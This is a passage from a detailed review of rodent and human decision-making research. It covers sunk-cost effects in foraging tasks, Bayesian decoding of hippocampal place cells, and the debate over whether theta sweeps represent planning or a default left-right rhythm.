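Versions of the task without an offer zone support the idea that commitment matters more than the layout of the track. When delays were unpredictable, time already waited had no effect on rats for roughly the first five seconds, about as long as they took to decide whether to stay. When each restaurant had a fixed delay that the rats had already learned, they seemed to decide before they arrived, and the effect began at once. But the behaviour of mice that had an offer zone and had not yet learned to use it fitted a model that counted all their time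 in the wait zone, including the seconds when they were apparently still deciding.

The reason waiting makes it harder to leave is less clear. Redish and colleagues suggest that quitting means recognising a mistake, and that the mistake grows with the time spent waiting. They also suggest that the countdown itself becomes attractive because it often leads to food. That would explain why the effect is missing from the offer zone, where the tone doesn't change. But with ten seconds left, the tone has the same pitch whichever offer the rat accepted, so the pitch at that moment can't explain why a rat that has waited longer is less likely to leave.

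### Could selective quitting explain it?

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, argue that the sunk cost pattern can appear in an agent that ignores sunk costs. In their example, an economist sometimes queues for good coffee. Her motivation varies from day to day and drifts while she waits, and she leaves if it drops too far. Her longest waits therefore fall mostly on days when she badly wanted coffee and was likely to stay from the start.

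Their simulated agent works the same way. It has a willingness to wait, measured in seconds, which varies around a threshold of 18 with a standard deviation of 5. It accepts an offer if its willingness exceeds the delay. Its willingness then changes at random every second, and the agent quits if it falls below the time remaining:

accept if willingness at the start > offered delay

quit if current willingness < time remaining

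With these numbers, the agent accepts about 73% of 15-second offers but 8% of 25-second offers. Its average willingness when it accepts is about 20 seconds for the shorter offer and 27 for the longer one. With ten seconds left on either offer, the agent quits if its willingness is below ten, but on the longer offer its willingness typically started much further above ten. It is therefore more likely to stay on the longer offer, even though the time already spent plays no part in its decision. Quitting adds to this bias by removing the trials on which willingness drifted down.

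Redish and colleagues replied by rerunning the model with changes. When they made the agent accept every offer, the link between time waited and starting willingness weakened, but the apparent sunk-cost effect was just as strong. Across 36 combinations of settings, the strength of that link did not predict the size of the effect. The effect disappeared when they kept the quitting level from falling during the countdown and willingness from drifting upwards. They concluded that these two features built sensitivity to sunk costs into the model.

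This is a good answer to the claim that selection at the moment of acceptance explains everything, but a weaker answer to selective quitting in general. In the original model, the quitting level equals the time remaining, so it is ten whenever ten seconds are left, however long the agent has waited. The trials that have survived to that point differ with the time already waited. Ott and colleagues had argued that survival also depends on how willingness drifts during the wait, but the reply measured only the selection of starting willingness.

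The reply makes a stronger argument from data on individual animals. The model could not reproduce both a typical animal's quitting and the size of its sunk-cost effect, so this version of the model is probably wrong. That still doesn't prove that the animals count the time they have spent. A related result in *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* has the same weakness. Mice could press a lever many times for a reward, and the experimenters looked for sunk costs by comparing presses already made with presses remaining. A mouse that has made more presses with the same number left has also taken on a larger job, perhaps because it was more motivated.

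The dispute matters for planning because Redish's group treats the difference between the zones as evidence for a separate deliberative process in the offer zone. The simulated agent has no such process and uses one quantity in both zones. Time starts to matter after acceptance only because the drift and the countdown start then.

### People on the same task

In Web-Surf, the first human version of the task, people have 30 minutes to collect four-second video clips from four categories, including kittens and bike accidents. A download bar shows the wait for each clip, and people click to accept or skip it. Because clicking leaves no path to measure, researchers at Wabash College built Movie Row, in which people steer around a virtual track to reach the clips, and Candy Row, in which dispensers deliver real snacks.

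The analysis covered 326 people, about 60 of whom did Candy Row. People had higher thresholds for the rewards they said they liked best, so the thresholds reflected real preferences. The thresholds were unrelated to how people answered questions about waiting for hypothetical money or food, so they did not measure patience in general. Some online participants preferred long delays, which gave them time to do something else.

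*Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation* found that these people paused and turned near threshold, which resembles VTE in rodents. They were slowest to decide when they skipped an offer after accepting the previous one, which fits the idea that skipping overrides a default.

The other results match less well. Once people had accepted an offer, they quit only 0.7% of the time, and only 62 of 296 ever quit in their first session. The sunk-cost effect was present but rested on very few decisions. The experimenters therefore looked for a second sunk-cost effect, based on where people stood as they entered the offer zone. Those who entered halfway towards the waiting area accepted about 5% more bad offers than those who entered at the centre. But they also had a shorter distance to travel to accept an offer and a longer one to skip it. These distances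 are future costs, so the difference may not be a sunk-cost effect.

People and rats responded in opposite ways to passing up a good offer and then meeting a bad one. People were less likely to accept the bad offer than in the comparison cases, and they paused less. A person who happened to be in a mood to skip offers would do the same, so this is not clear evidence of regret.

*Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports an online Web-Surf experiment in which the sunk-cost effect disappeared when people also had to watch for a button changing colour. This may be because people have to notice time passing before it can influence them. Distracted people may also reconsider less often, which would give them fewer chances to quit selectively.

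Human VTE outside foraging follows a pattern also seen in rats. Santos-Pata and Verschure (2018), in *Human Vicarious Trial and Error Is Predictive of Spatial Navigation Performance*, had 20 people find objects in a virtual maze. Head turning at the first junction fell quickly over the first few trials and stayed lower on a route that came up often than on a rarer one. More head turning was associated with longer, slower journeys. But coloured patches on the walls were the only guide to location, so people who were lost had good reason to look around, whether or not they were imagining routes.

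In *Scientific American*'s "Why It's So Hard to Junk Bad Decisions", the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik argued that when very different species make the same bad choice, there must be a reason evolution has not removed it. That is a good reason to look for a common cause, but different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour when animals face the same problem. Slowing down near the cut-off is the clearest similarity between people and rodents, but it reveals little about how either decides, because almost any process that compares a delay with a cut-off will do the same. Quitting and the response to a missed bargain could reveal more, and the species differ in both.

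## How hippocampal theta sequences are decoded at choice points

Researchers have to decode the activity of a pausing rat's place cells to find out whether the cells represent the arms ahead. Decoding involves several choices, some of which can change the answer.

### Mapping where each cell fires

Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, set out the basic method. A rat runs around a maze while electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. The experimenters divide the maze into small segments and calculate each cell's firing rate in every segment:

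firing rate at x = spikes fired at x ÷ time spent at x

A cell that fires 40 spikes during the four seconds a rat spends at the start of the left arm has a firing rate of 10 spikes a second there. If we counted spikes without dividing by time, any spot where the rat lingered would look like a place the cell preferred. The region where a cell's firing rate is highest is its place field.

Place cells fire for the rat's current location and for locations slightly ahead. Drieu and Zugaro (2019), in *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, describe the timing of this firing, a pattern called phase precession. As a rat enters a cell's place field, the cell fires late in the theta cycle. On each later cycle it fires a little earlier, until the rat leaves the field. The rat is always leaving some fields while entering others, so within one cycle the cells for places it is leaving fire first and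 the cells for places ahead fire last. This order makes the sweep run ahead of the rat.

A map built from every spike would mix the rat's current location with places it has not reached. In *Dorsal hippocampus represents locations to avoid as well as locations to approach*, Calvin, Erickson and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using only spikes from the part of the theta cycle that normally matches the rat's current location. They also made separate maps for running out, running back and standing still, because many place cells fire differently in each direction.

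### From a few spikes to a probability

The next step is to cut the recording into short windows and ask which location best explains the spikes in each one. The usual decoder assumes that spikes follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events occur when only their average rate is known. If a cell fires at an average rate of f(x) at location x, the chance that it fires n spikes in a window of τ seconds is:

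P(n spikes, given x) = (f(x) × τ)ⁿ × e^(−f(x) × τ) ÷ n!

The decoder also assumes that, at a given location, each cell fires independently of the others, so it can multiply their chances together. Bayes' rule then turns the probability of the spikes given a location into the probability of a location given the spikes. If every location is equally likely beforehand, the result is:

P(x, given all spikes) = C × f₁(x)^n₁ × f₂(x)^n₂ × … × e^(−τ × (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …))

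n₁ is the number of spikes from cell 1, and so on. C is the number that makes the probabilities of all locations add up to 1.

Take an invented example with three cells and three locations. The table gives each cell's firing rate in spikes a second.

| | Stem | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Cell B | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Cell C | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | 28 | 26 | 20 |

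The rat is in the stem, approaching the fork. In a window of 0.05 seconds, cell A is silent, cell B fires twice and cell C fires once. Leaving out C, the scores are:

- Stem: 20⁰ × 4² × 4¹ × e^(−1.4) = 64 × 0.247 = 15.8
- Left arm: 2⁰ × 20² × 4¹ × e^(−1.3) = 1,600 × 0.273 = 436
- Right arm: 2⁰ × 2² × 16¹ × e^(−1.0) = 64 × 0.368 = 23.5

Dividing each score by their total, about 475, gives the left arm a probability of 92%. This representation is non-local because the rat is still in the stem.

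However, this estimate is sensitive to small changes in spike counts. The next table shows the estimate for the same invented cells when cell B fires once instead of twice, and when no cell fires.

| Spikes from A, B and C | Stem | Left arm | Right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 1 | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| 0, 1, 1 | 11% | 58% | 31% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 28% | 31% | 41% |

Removing one spike lowers the decoded probability of the left arm from near certainty to little better than even. This kind of decoder always produces an answer, however weak the evidence, so with no spikes it favors the right arm simply because these cells fire least there.

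Real experiments use more cells, but their windows can be even shorter. In three half-second samples from Zhang and colleagues, 25 cells together fired 5, 22 and 31 spikes. At those rates, a 20-millisecond window would contain about one spike or none. Researchers therefore look for a consistent path across several windows, or pool the spikes from half a theta cycle. The independence assumption can also make a result look too certain. If two cells tend to fire together for reasons unrelated to location, the formula counts one event as two pieces of evidence.

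### Decoding error and shuffle tests

The simplest way to check a decoder is to compare its estimate of a running rat's position with the position recorded by a camera. Zhang and colleagues built maps from seven minutes of one rat's running and tested them on the next seven. The errors of their best methods were within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum.

That accuracy does not extend to sweeps. With 20 to 30 cells, the best decoding window was about a second long, which covers about eight theta cycles and blurs the sweeps within them. The methods were also most accurate when they assumed that position changes smoothly, but that assumption would tend to suppress a real jump to a distant arm. A camera cannot record a place the rat is only imagining, so nobody can measure the decoding error for such places. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the decoded path tended to jump erratically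 when a rat stopped running. These jumps, which occur during the pauses that researchers want to explain, could be noise, or the cells could be representing somewhere else.

Researchers use shuffle tests to check whether a pattern could have arisen by chance. They scramble one feature of the data many times, repeat the analysis each time and count how often the scrambled data show a pattern as strong as the real one. Suppose the decoded arm alternates between left and right over six theta cycles. Three lefts and three rights can occur in 20 orders, two of which alternate perfectly, so chance would produce perfect alternation 10% of the time. With eight cycles, four left and four right, the figure falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%.

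Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021), in *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, tested individual sweeps against shuffled data. They considered only theta cycles in which at least five cells in a brain region fired, decoded location every 20 milliseconds and measured how well the estimates followed a straight path along the maze. They kept the sweeps that fit such a path better than shuffled data did, and the findings held when they required ten cells and used other shuffles. This kind of test can show that the firing is ordered, but ordered firing could serve some purpose other than choosing.

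### How far ahead the sweeps reach

In 2007, Adam Johnson and Redish revived the idea of an inner search with recordings from CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus, in rats pausing at a choice point. The location decoded from this activity moved ahead of the rat, down one arm and then the other.

Sweeps that run ahead of a rat are not enough to show planning, though, because they also occur when the rat has no choice to make, as on a straight track, where phase precession produces them. Drieu and Zugaro favour a role in memory because a sweep makes cells for neighbouring places fire within dozens of milliseconds of one another, which suits the process that strengthens connections between neurons. A rat could therefore produce sweeps at a fork because it is learning the route.

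A link between the sweeps and the rat's goal would be better evidence. Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, found that sweeps reached further ahead when rats were travelling to a distant goal than to a near one, and that their reach helped to predict where the rat would stop. Once rats arrived, the reach was similar wherever they had started, so it does not simply reflect the distance already travelled. If sweeps were only a by-product of moving through place fields, the destination should not affect their reach like this. But the sweeps could also change to match a destination the rat had already chosen, so the result does not show that they helped it decide.

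Theta sweeps were not linked to goals in every task. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* followed rats as they learned the location of a rewarded well. Their sweeps covered ground faster as they learned, and this increase in speed accompanied better navigation to the goal. But the sweeps also sped up during random foraging, and during learning the sweeps were faster when the rats foraged than when they searched for the goal. The study concluded that the sweeps were not goal-oriented. By contrast, *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation* found that sweeps pointed towards remembered goals in a different maze.

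### Alternating between the arms

Kay, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus*, recorded 1,756 cells from 12 rats on a maze with a central stem and two side arms. On each run out from the centre, the rat had to choose the arm it had not visited last time. Some cells for the left arm alternated with cells for the right arm, each firing on every other theta cycle.

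To see whether whole populations of cells also alternated between the two arms, Kay and colleagues decoded location as the rats approached the fork. They found 141 stretches in which the decoded arm switched between left and right over at least four successive theta cycles. When they shuffled the order of the cycles 10,000 times, alternation was as common as in the real data in only 0.34% of shuffles. They also tested each stretch separately, and 93 were unlikely to have occurred by chance. The shuffle of the whole dataset is the better evidence, because they had selected the 141 stretches for their alternation.

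Place cells represented the arm the rat did not go on to choose mainly in the second half of the theta cycle, when they normally represent locations ahead. Individual cells were also more likely to skip every other cycle as a rat approached the fork than on its way back, when the choice was over. Both findings fit the idea that the rat was representing its options, and the second suggests that having a choice to make increases the alternation.

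But the alternation often occurred while rats were running fast, without any head scanning. A rat running at 50 centimetres a second goes through about eight theta cycles in the last half metre before a fork, enough to represent each arm four times. The rat therefore does not need to pause just to represent both arms. It might still need to pause for something slower, such as judging which arm is better, but recordings of place cells alone cannot show whether it does.

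The decoded arm also did not reliably predict which way the rat turned. This would be expected if the rat were considering both options, since some of the activity must then represent the option it rejects. It would also be expected if the alternation were an automatic rhythm that played no part in the choice.

### Where the choice appears

If the hippocampus represents both arms, another part of the brain may make the choice. Tang and colleagues tested this by recording from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex at the same time. Nine rats learned the same kind of alternation task in a single day, reaching 81% correct on the outward runs. The researchers recorded an average of about 44 place cells and 30 prefrontal cells per session.

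The prefrontal cells also fired in ordered sequences within theta cycles, tracing paths along the maze. About 70% of the hippocampal sequences and 60% of the prefrontal ones ran forwards, at roughly 4 to 15 times the rat's running speed. The hippocampal sequences represented the alternatives, while the prefrontal sequences predicted the arm the rat was about to choose.

The rat may already have chosen by the time these sweeps occur, which is the main reason to doubt that the hippocampus proposes routes and the prefrontal cortex selects one. Tang and colleagues also decoded activity in windows of 120 milliseconds, long enough to blur the individual sweeps. They could predict the rat's choice better than chance from this slower activity in either region while the rat was still in the stem. So the fast sequences in the hippocampus represented the alternatives while its slower activity already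 differed according to the coming choice. The rat could have been checking a decision it had made earlier, or the sweeps could have had no influence on the decision.

Trials on which the rats chose wrongly raise a similar doubt. Tang and colleagues found that the fast sequences in both regions had the same pattern on those trials as on correct ones, but that the replay between runs, before the choice, differed. The difference between a correct and a wrong choice in this task may therefore arise before the rat sets off.

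### Danger ahead and behind

Theta is strongest when a rat is moving, but Wang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Mental exploration of future choices during immobility theta oscillations*, found that sweeps also occur when it stands still. In a memory task, theta sequences represented distant places more often when rats were motionless than when they were moving, especially the place the rat would choose next. Replay could also represent future locations, but it was rare and was biased towards places the rats visited often. Sweeps are therefore a plausible source of look-ahead during a motionless pause as well as during running.

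Calvin and colleagues in Redish's group asked what rats represent when the place ahead is dangerous. Six rats ran along a track between a nest and a feeder, passing a Lego robot. On attack days, after the first 15 laps, the robot had a one-in-five chance of screeching and lunging whenever a rat crossed an unmarked line. The rats began to pause on the way to the feeder, and sometimes turned back before reaching it.

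In the half second before a retreat, the part of the theta cycle that usually encodes places ahead represented the robot and the attack line more strongly than it did when rats passed the same spot without retreating. This timing is of limited help because Calvin and colleagues measured from the moment the rat's head began to turn. By then the rat had usually stopped moving forward and may already have decided to give up.

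After the rat turned, its theta sequences mostly swept towards the nest but still included the robot, now behind the rat, so they covered more than the path it was about to run. When the rat paused and then went on, the sequences represented both the robot and the feeder more than usual. A conflict between two urges would not require either representation, so these recordings suggest that the rats were at least registering where the danger and the food were, though they do not show that the rats compared the two.

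The recordings from the nest show how much a result can depend on the map used to decode it. Rats hesitated there for longer after an attack, and the decoder found the robot's location more often in brief bursts of activity that mostly coincided with sharp-wave ripples. When Calvin and colleagues decoded the same bursts with maps made before the first attack, the increase disappeared. When they used maps made after the attack, the decoder found the robot's location more often even in bursts from before it. The attack had changed where the cells fired on the track, with new place fields appearing near the robot, but not which cells took part in the bursts.

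Calvin and colleagues suggest that this could itself be a mechanism of worry, since random bursts would now represent the robot more often. That would require the rest of the brain to interpret the cells according to the new map, which the experiment did not test. In five other rats, the anti-anxiety drug diazepam reduced retreats and pauses and greatly weakened the ripples. The rats still hesitated longer in the nest after an attack, which makes it less likely that the bursts caused the hesitation.

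### After a change of mind

When a rat turns back halfway down an arm, researchers have a clear moment at which to look for new options in its neural activity. In *Naturalistic behavior and self-generated neural activity predictive of self-correction* (2026), Gu and colleagues devised a task in which rats did this often, because its rules went against their natural foraging habits. Shijie Gu describes the experiment in *This is your brain when you change your mind* (2025). Five rats learned to collect milk from four outer arms in a fixed order, returning to a home arm between visits. Each outer arm was a metre long, so mistakes wasted time and effort. Some rats changed their minds on up to a fifth of their attempts, and on average their final choice was better than their first.

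The location decoded from hippocampal activity stayed close to the rat's real position until the rat stopped. As the rat began to leave the arm, the decoded location moved ahead towards the end of that arm, as if the rat had kept going. Distant alternatives appeared only after the rat had begun to turn back, often in time with the theta rhythm. Imagining a better arm therefore cannot have made the rats stop or turn back, unless earlier representations of it were too weak or brief for the decoder to detect.

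They may still have helped the rat choose where to go next. According to Gu, the arms that appeared predicted the rat's next destination, with an effect size of 1.9, and rats were more likely to choose correctly when other arms had appeared, with an effect size of 1.4. Gu illustrates the second figure with a rise from 50% correct to 70%. But the kind of regression used for the first figure normally gives an odds ratio, and if the second figure is also an odds ratio, the rise would be from 50% to about 58%.

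These correlations could have other explanations. A rat that has already chosen its next arm may represent that arm because it is about to go there, and knowing the milk order well may lead a rat both to choose correctly and to represent more of the maze.

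## Goal-directed sweeps or a default left-right rhythm

Kay and colleagues found that place-cell activity alternated between the left and right arms of a maze, as if the rats were considering each option in turn. Later recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a main source of input to the hippocampus, suggest a simpler explanation. These sweeps of activity may alternate between left and right wherever a rat goes, so at a fork they would point to each arm in turn even if the rat were not weighing its options.

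### Alternation without a choice

Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025), in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, recorded from the medial entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum while 16 rats searched for crumbs in a square arena. About a quarter of the cells were grid cells, which fire at a regular lattice of locations across the floor. Within a theta cycle, the location decoded from the cells' activity typically swept out from the rat in a straight line, about 24 degrees to one side of its head direction. Sweeps averaged 22.5 centimetres in length, and each usually went to the opposite side from the one before. Of all sets of three successive sweeps, 80% alternated fully, compared with 61% when the researchers shuffled the directions.

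These rats faced no fork and had no fixed goal. The left-right alternation also appeared in darkness, in an unfamiliar room and during REM sleep, when a rat isn't going anywhere. On narrow raised tracks, the sweeps ran off the edge into places the rat had never visited and could not reach. A plan consists of things an animal might do, so these sweeps are hard to describe as plans.

Place cells showed the same pattern. In six rats with recordings from both the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, the sweeps in the two regions pointed to the same side in 70% of the cycles that could be compared, and the hippocampal sweeps lagged by about 19 milliseconds. We would expect this if the hippocampus inherits its sweeps from the entorhinal cortex, although a third region could also drive both with different delays.

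Vollan and colleagues suggest that alternation is an efficient way to survey the surroundings. They simulated an agent that chose each sweep to overlap as little as possible with the area its earlier sweeps had covered. When the agent moved in a straight line, it settled into alternating between sweeps 33 degrees to the left and right.

A similar idea can also support planning. Ujfalussy and Orbán (2022), in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, argued that successive theta cycles represent different samples from the paths a rat might take. An animal that has not decided where to go would benefit from different samples, so alternation alone doesn't count against planning. The sweeps off the edge of the track are a bigger problem for this view, because the rat could not take those paths.

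The circuit may not need to calculate coverage. In *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation*, the theta rhythm and a brief drop in the responsiveness of recently active cells are enough to make simulated sweeps alternate. *A Bihemispheric Circuit Mechanism Underlies Alternating Theta Sweeps in Parahippocampal Networks* proposes that direction-sensitive cells in the two halves of the brain take turns inhibiting each other. When the experimenters silenced the entorhinal region on one side, sweeps shifted towards the opposite side. Either mechanism would keep sweeps alternating whether or not the animal had a decision to make.

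However, Vollan and colleagues counted sweeps in awake rats only when the animals were running faster than 15 centimetres a second, and the left-right alternation became more regular the faster and straighter they ran. Sweeps may follow a different pattern in a rat that has stopped at a fork.

### How a straight sweep can look like two options

Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026), in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*, tested whether the left-right rhythm alone could produce the alternation between maze arms. Their simulated rat runs up the one-metre stem of a T-shaped maze. Each theta cycle lasts a tenth of a second. For the first half, the entorhinal signal stays at the rat's location. For the second half, it moves away at 8 metres a second, 20 degrees to the left of the rat's heading on one cycle and 20 degrees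 to the right on the next, ignoring the shape of the maze. The size of each sweep follows from these numbers:

length = 8 × 0.05 = 0.40 metres

distance forwards = 0.40 × cos 20° = 0.38 metres

distance sideways = 0.40 × sin 20° = 0.14 metres

Each place cell then fires according to the distance d, in metres, between the signal and the centre of the cell's place field:

firing rate = 20 × e^(−d² ÷ (2 × 0.15²))

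If the rat is 20 centimetres short of the junction, a left sweep ends outside the maze, 18 centimetres beyond the crossbar of the T and 14 centimetres to the left. The closest cells in the left arm are 18 centimetres from that point and fire at about 10 spikes a second. The matching cells in the right arm are 33 centimetres away and fire at about 2 spikes a second.

In the last step, decoding, each sweep is matched to the closest location on the track, because the decoder has maps only for places the rat has visited. The best match is the left arm on one cycle and the right arm on the next. The decoded location therefore alternates between the two options even though nothing in the simulation represents a choice or a reward. Further down the stem, the best match for either sweep is the stem ahead, so both look like ordinary forward sweeps.

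The simulated sweeps are longer than the average of 27 centimetres that Vollan and colleagues measured in place cells. But Nakano and colleagues also combined sweeps of 20, 28 and 40 centimetres, as grid cells with different spacings would produce, and the decoded location still alternated between the arms. The left-right rhythm is therefore enough to produce the pattern, though it may not be the cause in real rats.

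### Alternation where the turn is fixed

Nakano and colleagues reanalysed Vollan and colleagues' recordings from a rat in an M-shaped maze, which is like a T-maze with arms that turn back at the corners. The rat had to alternate between the left and right arms, returning to the central stem each time. The recordings covered 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells from the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum.

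As the rat approached the fork on its outward runs, sweeps in its place cells alternated between the arms. Entorhinal cells that preferred the matching direction fired first, by about 35 milliseconds on average. Nakano and colleagues then looked at two situations that required less of a decision:

- On the way back from a side arm, the rule always required a turn into the central stem. The sweeps still alternated, between the stem and the arm on the far side.
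- At the outer corners, the track led only one way. Cells for the arm ahead still alternated with cells for the corner itself.

The corners are stronger evidence than the return runs. A returning rat could have run on into the far arm, so it might have been considering that mistake. At a corner it had no other route, although on 4 of the 20 runs in the main analysis it briefly stepped into the corner before continuing. The result held at most corners, but in one of the four conditions the grouping of place cells was not statistically significant.

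The results at the corners also show how decoding can hide the rhythm. When Nakano and colleagues treated the track as a single line, the decoded sweeps ran forwards along the arm. The alternation appeared only when they considered the place fields' positions in two dimensions.

They also tested whether the sweeps left the maze or bent to follow the track. A straight sweep overshoots the crossbar once the rat gets close, so cells that represent the arms should fire most strongly before the rat reaches the fork. If sweeps follow the track, those cells should fire most strongly at the fork. Firing peaked before the fork, as expected for straight sweeps, but this is weak evidence. The difference was small, and the analysis first picked out the position with the highest firing, which makes some difference likely by chance. Vollan and colleagues have better evidence for sweeps that leave the track,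 because they used grid-cell maps from an earlier session in an open arena, so their decoder could return places off the track.

The main limitation is that the M-maze data come from one rat. A constant rhythm also would not by itself predict the extra alternation that Kay and colleagues saw in their 12 rats on the way to the fork. It might predict this if the rats ran faster or straighter on the way there, since alternation is most regular under those conditions.

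### Sweeps towards a remembered goal

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a maze in which rats can rarely run straight to their goal. In *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from five rats on the Honeycomb maze, a set of 61 hexagonal platforms that rise and sink separately. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds until two neighbouring platforms rise, then steps onto one of them. It repeats this until it reaches an unmarked goal platform whose location it has learned. Rats often turn on the spot while they wait, so the directions of the goal, the rat's movement and its head frequently differ.

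The researchers decoded 137,651 sweeps. For each one they measured the angle between the sweep and a reference direction, such as the direction of the goal. They then calculated how tightly the angles clustered:

R = √((sum of cosines)² + (sum of sines)²) ÷ number of sweeps

R is 1 if every sweep makes the same angle with the reference direction and close to 0 if the angles are evenly scattered. The sweeps clustered most tightly around the direction of the goal, less tightly around the direction of movement and least around the direction of the head. When a rat moved away from the goal, its sweeps ran from places in front of it to places behind it. Four rats later learned a new goal, and their sweeps then pointed more towards the new location than the old one.

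A left-right rhythm could produce these results if it were centred on the goal, but not if it were centred on the rat's head. If sweeps alternated between 24 degrees left and 24 degrees right of the goal, R would be cos 24°, or 0.91. A high R therefore shows what the sweeps are centred on, but not whether they still alternate.

Yu and colleagues found a similar goal bias in four rats from another experiment, which used an open arena. These rats switched between searching for food in random places and returning to a fixed home location. The bias towards home was about twice as strong on the return trips, so the sweeps depended on what the rat was doing as well as where it was.

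The evidence linking sweeps to choices comes from the last five seconds of each wait on the Honeycomb maze. This period resembles a pause at a fork more closely than running does, although the analysis left out moments when the rat was almost still. Yu and colleagues compared 24,200 sweeps before correct choices, in which the rat took the platform nearer the goal, with 7,938 before incorrect ones. Rats far from the goal made more mistakes but also had more closely aligned sweeps, so the researchers adjusted for distance. They then found that sweeps pointed more consistently towards the goal before correct choices. The difference was statistically significant in two analyses (p = 0.03 and p = 0.01), though both used one-sided tests on only five rats.

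The direction of a sweep did not predict which way the rat would face or move next, so the sweeps were probably not just preparation for a movement. But they could not have been plans for the next step either, because the rats did not yet know which platforms would rise.

Yu and colleagues conclude that theta sweeps are a neural basis for planning during navigation, but the evidence does not meet all three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning. A sweep towards the goal represents the goal's direction, and perhaps its distance, but not a sequence of steps that the rat could take or a comparison between platforms. A rat could choose well by stepping onto whichever platform lay closest to the direction of the goal, without looking ahead to where that step would lead. The link between sweeps and correct choices could also arise because a rat that remembers the goal clearly at a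 given moment has more accurate sweeps and makes a better choice, even if the sweeps have no effect on the choice.

### Chasing food on a string

Other recordings show both kinds of sweep in the same animals. Mesa (2026), in *New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate*, describes rats that either searched at random for water or learned where three water sources were. Sweeps alternated left and right in both tasks, but in the second they were interspersed with sweeps towards the goals. The study itself, *Goal-directed hippocampal theta sweeps during memory-guided navigation*, found that the sweeps towards goals predicted the path the rat was about to take.

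This may not contradict the result from the Honeycomb maze. A rat in an open arena can run straight to its goal, so a sweep that points at the goal also points along the rat's path. The Honeycomb maze separates the direction of the goal from the direction of travel, so it is a better test of what the sweeps represent.

A sweep towards food does not always require a remembered goal either. In 2026, Vollan, Schellenberger and colleagues asked in *Adaptive modulation of theta sweeps in the brain's navigation circuit* whether sweeps could adjust to a rat's needs from moment to moment. According to Mesa, as rats chased a piece of food on a string, their sweeps narrowed and pointed at the food even when it was out of reach. When a rat lost track of the food, its sweeps turned towards the food before the rat did.

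Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* (2026) raises a more mundane explanation, that the brain was preparing to turn the body and the head lagged behind. The Honeycomb result weakens this explanation for sweeps in general, but it comes from a different task and brain region. Edvard Moser, one of the researchers, told Mesa that he is tempted to call the effect attention, but that attention would also require the animal to ignore other things.

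Representations of distant places are the hardest for the default rhythm to explain. Nakano and colleagues cite work by Comrie and colleagues (2024) in which theta activity represented places far from the rat and changed as the rules and rewards of the task changed within a session. A straight sweep a few tens of centimetres long cannot reach such places, so the hippocampus would have to get these representations from another source or generate them itself.

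### Can both accounts be right?

Mesa reports that researchers are converging on a combined view, in which sweeps alternate by default and turn towards a target when the animal is pursuing or attending to something. Yu and colleagues built a model that works this way, in which a ring of simulated direction cells drives the place cells and an extra input can pull the ring's activity towards the goal. Sweeps point mainly at the goal when this input is present and otherwise alternate around the direction of movement.

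On this view, the default-rhythm and planning accounts are compatible, because the same circuit alternates between left and right sweeps when it has no target and produces goal-directed sweeps when it receives an added input. This also helps to explain why the early entorhinal recordings showed such a regular rhythm, since rats looking for scattered crumbs had no particular place to aim for.

The combined view still doesn't explain why rats in a T-maze or M-maze would represent both arms as options. In the M-maze, the arms turn back at the corners, so the reward lies behind the rat as it runs up the stem. Sweeps aimed at the reward would go backwards, but the sweeps went forwards, to the left and right. The evidence for goal-directed sweeps therefore gives little support to the original interpretation that the rat represents both arms as options. The default rhythm explains the alternation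 between arms without any planning.

An automatic rhythm could still be useful for planning. Other brain regions could use whatever the sweeps represent, even if the sweeps alternate left and right on a fixed schedule. Finding the source of the rhythm would therefore not settle whether the rat uses the sweeps to choose where to go.

### A maze with both arms on one side

Nakano and colleagues propose an experiment that would address both where the alternation comes from and how it is used. In their F-maze, both side arms are on the right of the stem. The rat faces the same task as in a T-maze, but the two options are no longer on its left and right.

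| Do sweeps alternate between the two arms? | Performance compared with a T-maze | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Better, worse or the same | The task shapes the sweeps, so a fixed left-right rhythm is not enough to explain them |
| No | Worse, or different in some other way | The rhythm is automatic, but other brain regions use it to help choose in a T-maze |
| No | About the same | The rat does not need the sweeps to choose |

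In the last case, the rat might rely on splitter cells, which fire differently at the same spot depending on where the animal has come from or is going.

The first result would be the most informative if the researchers defined alternation strictly. A rat running up an F-shaped maze reaches one arm before the other. Near the first arm, a right sweep would decode as entering that arm, while a left sweep would probably decode as continuing up the stem towards the second. A fixed left-right rhythm could therefore look like alternation between the two arms, unless the researchers counted a sweep as going to the second arm only when it entered that arm.

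A drop in performance would be harder to interpret. Both arms of an F-maze require a right turn, so rats might confuse them more easily than the arms of a T-maze, regardless of their sweeps.

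## Disrupting the rat brain while it decides

Recordings can show what a rat's brain represents before a choice, but not whether the choice depends on it. To test this dependence, researchers interfere with the brain and observe how the pause and the choice change. The main methods differ in what they remove and for how long.

| Method | What it removes | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | The neurons themselves, though some usually survive | Permanently, so other regions have time to compensate |
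| Drug inactivation | Most activity in one region, or in neurons engineered to respond to the drug | Usually hours |
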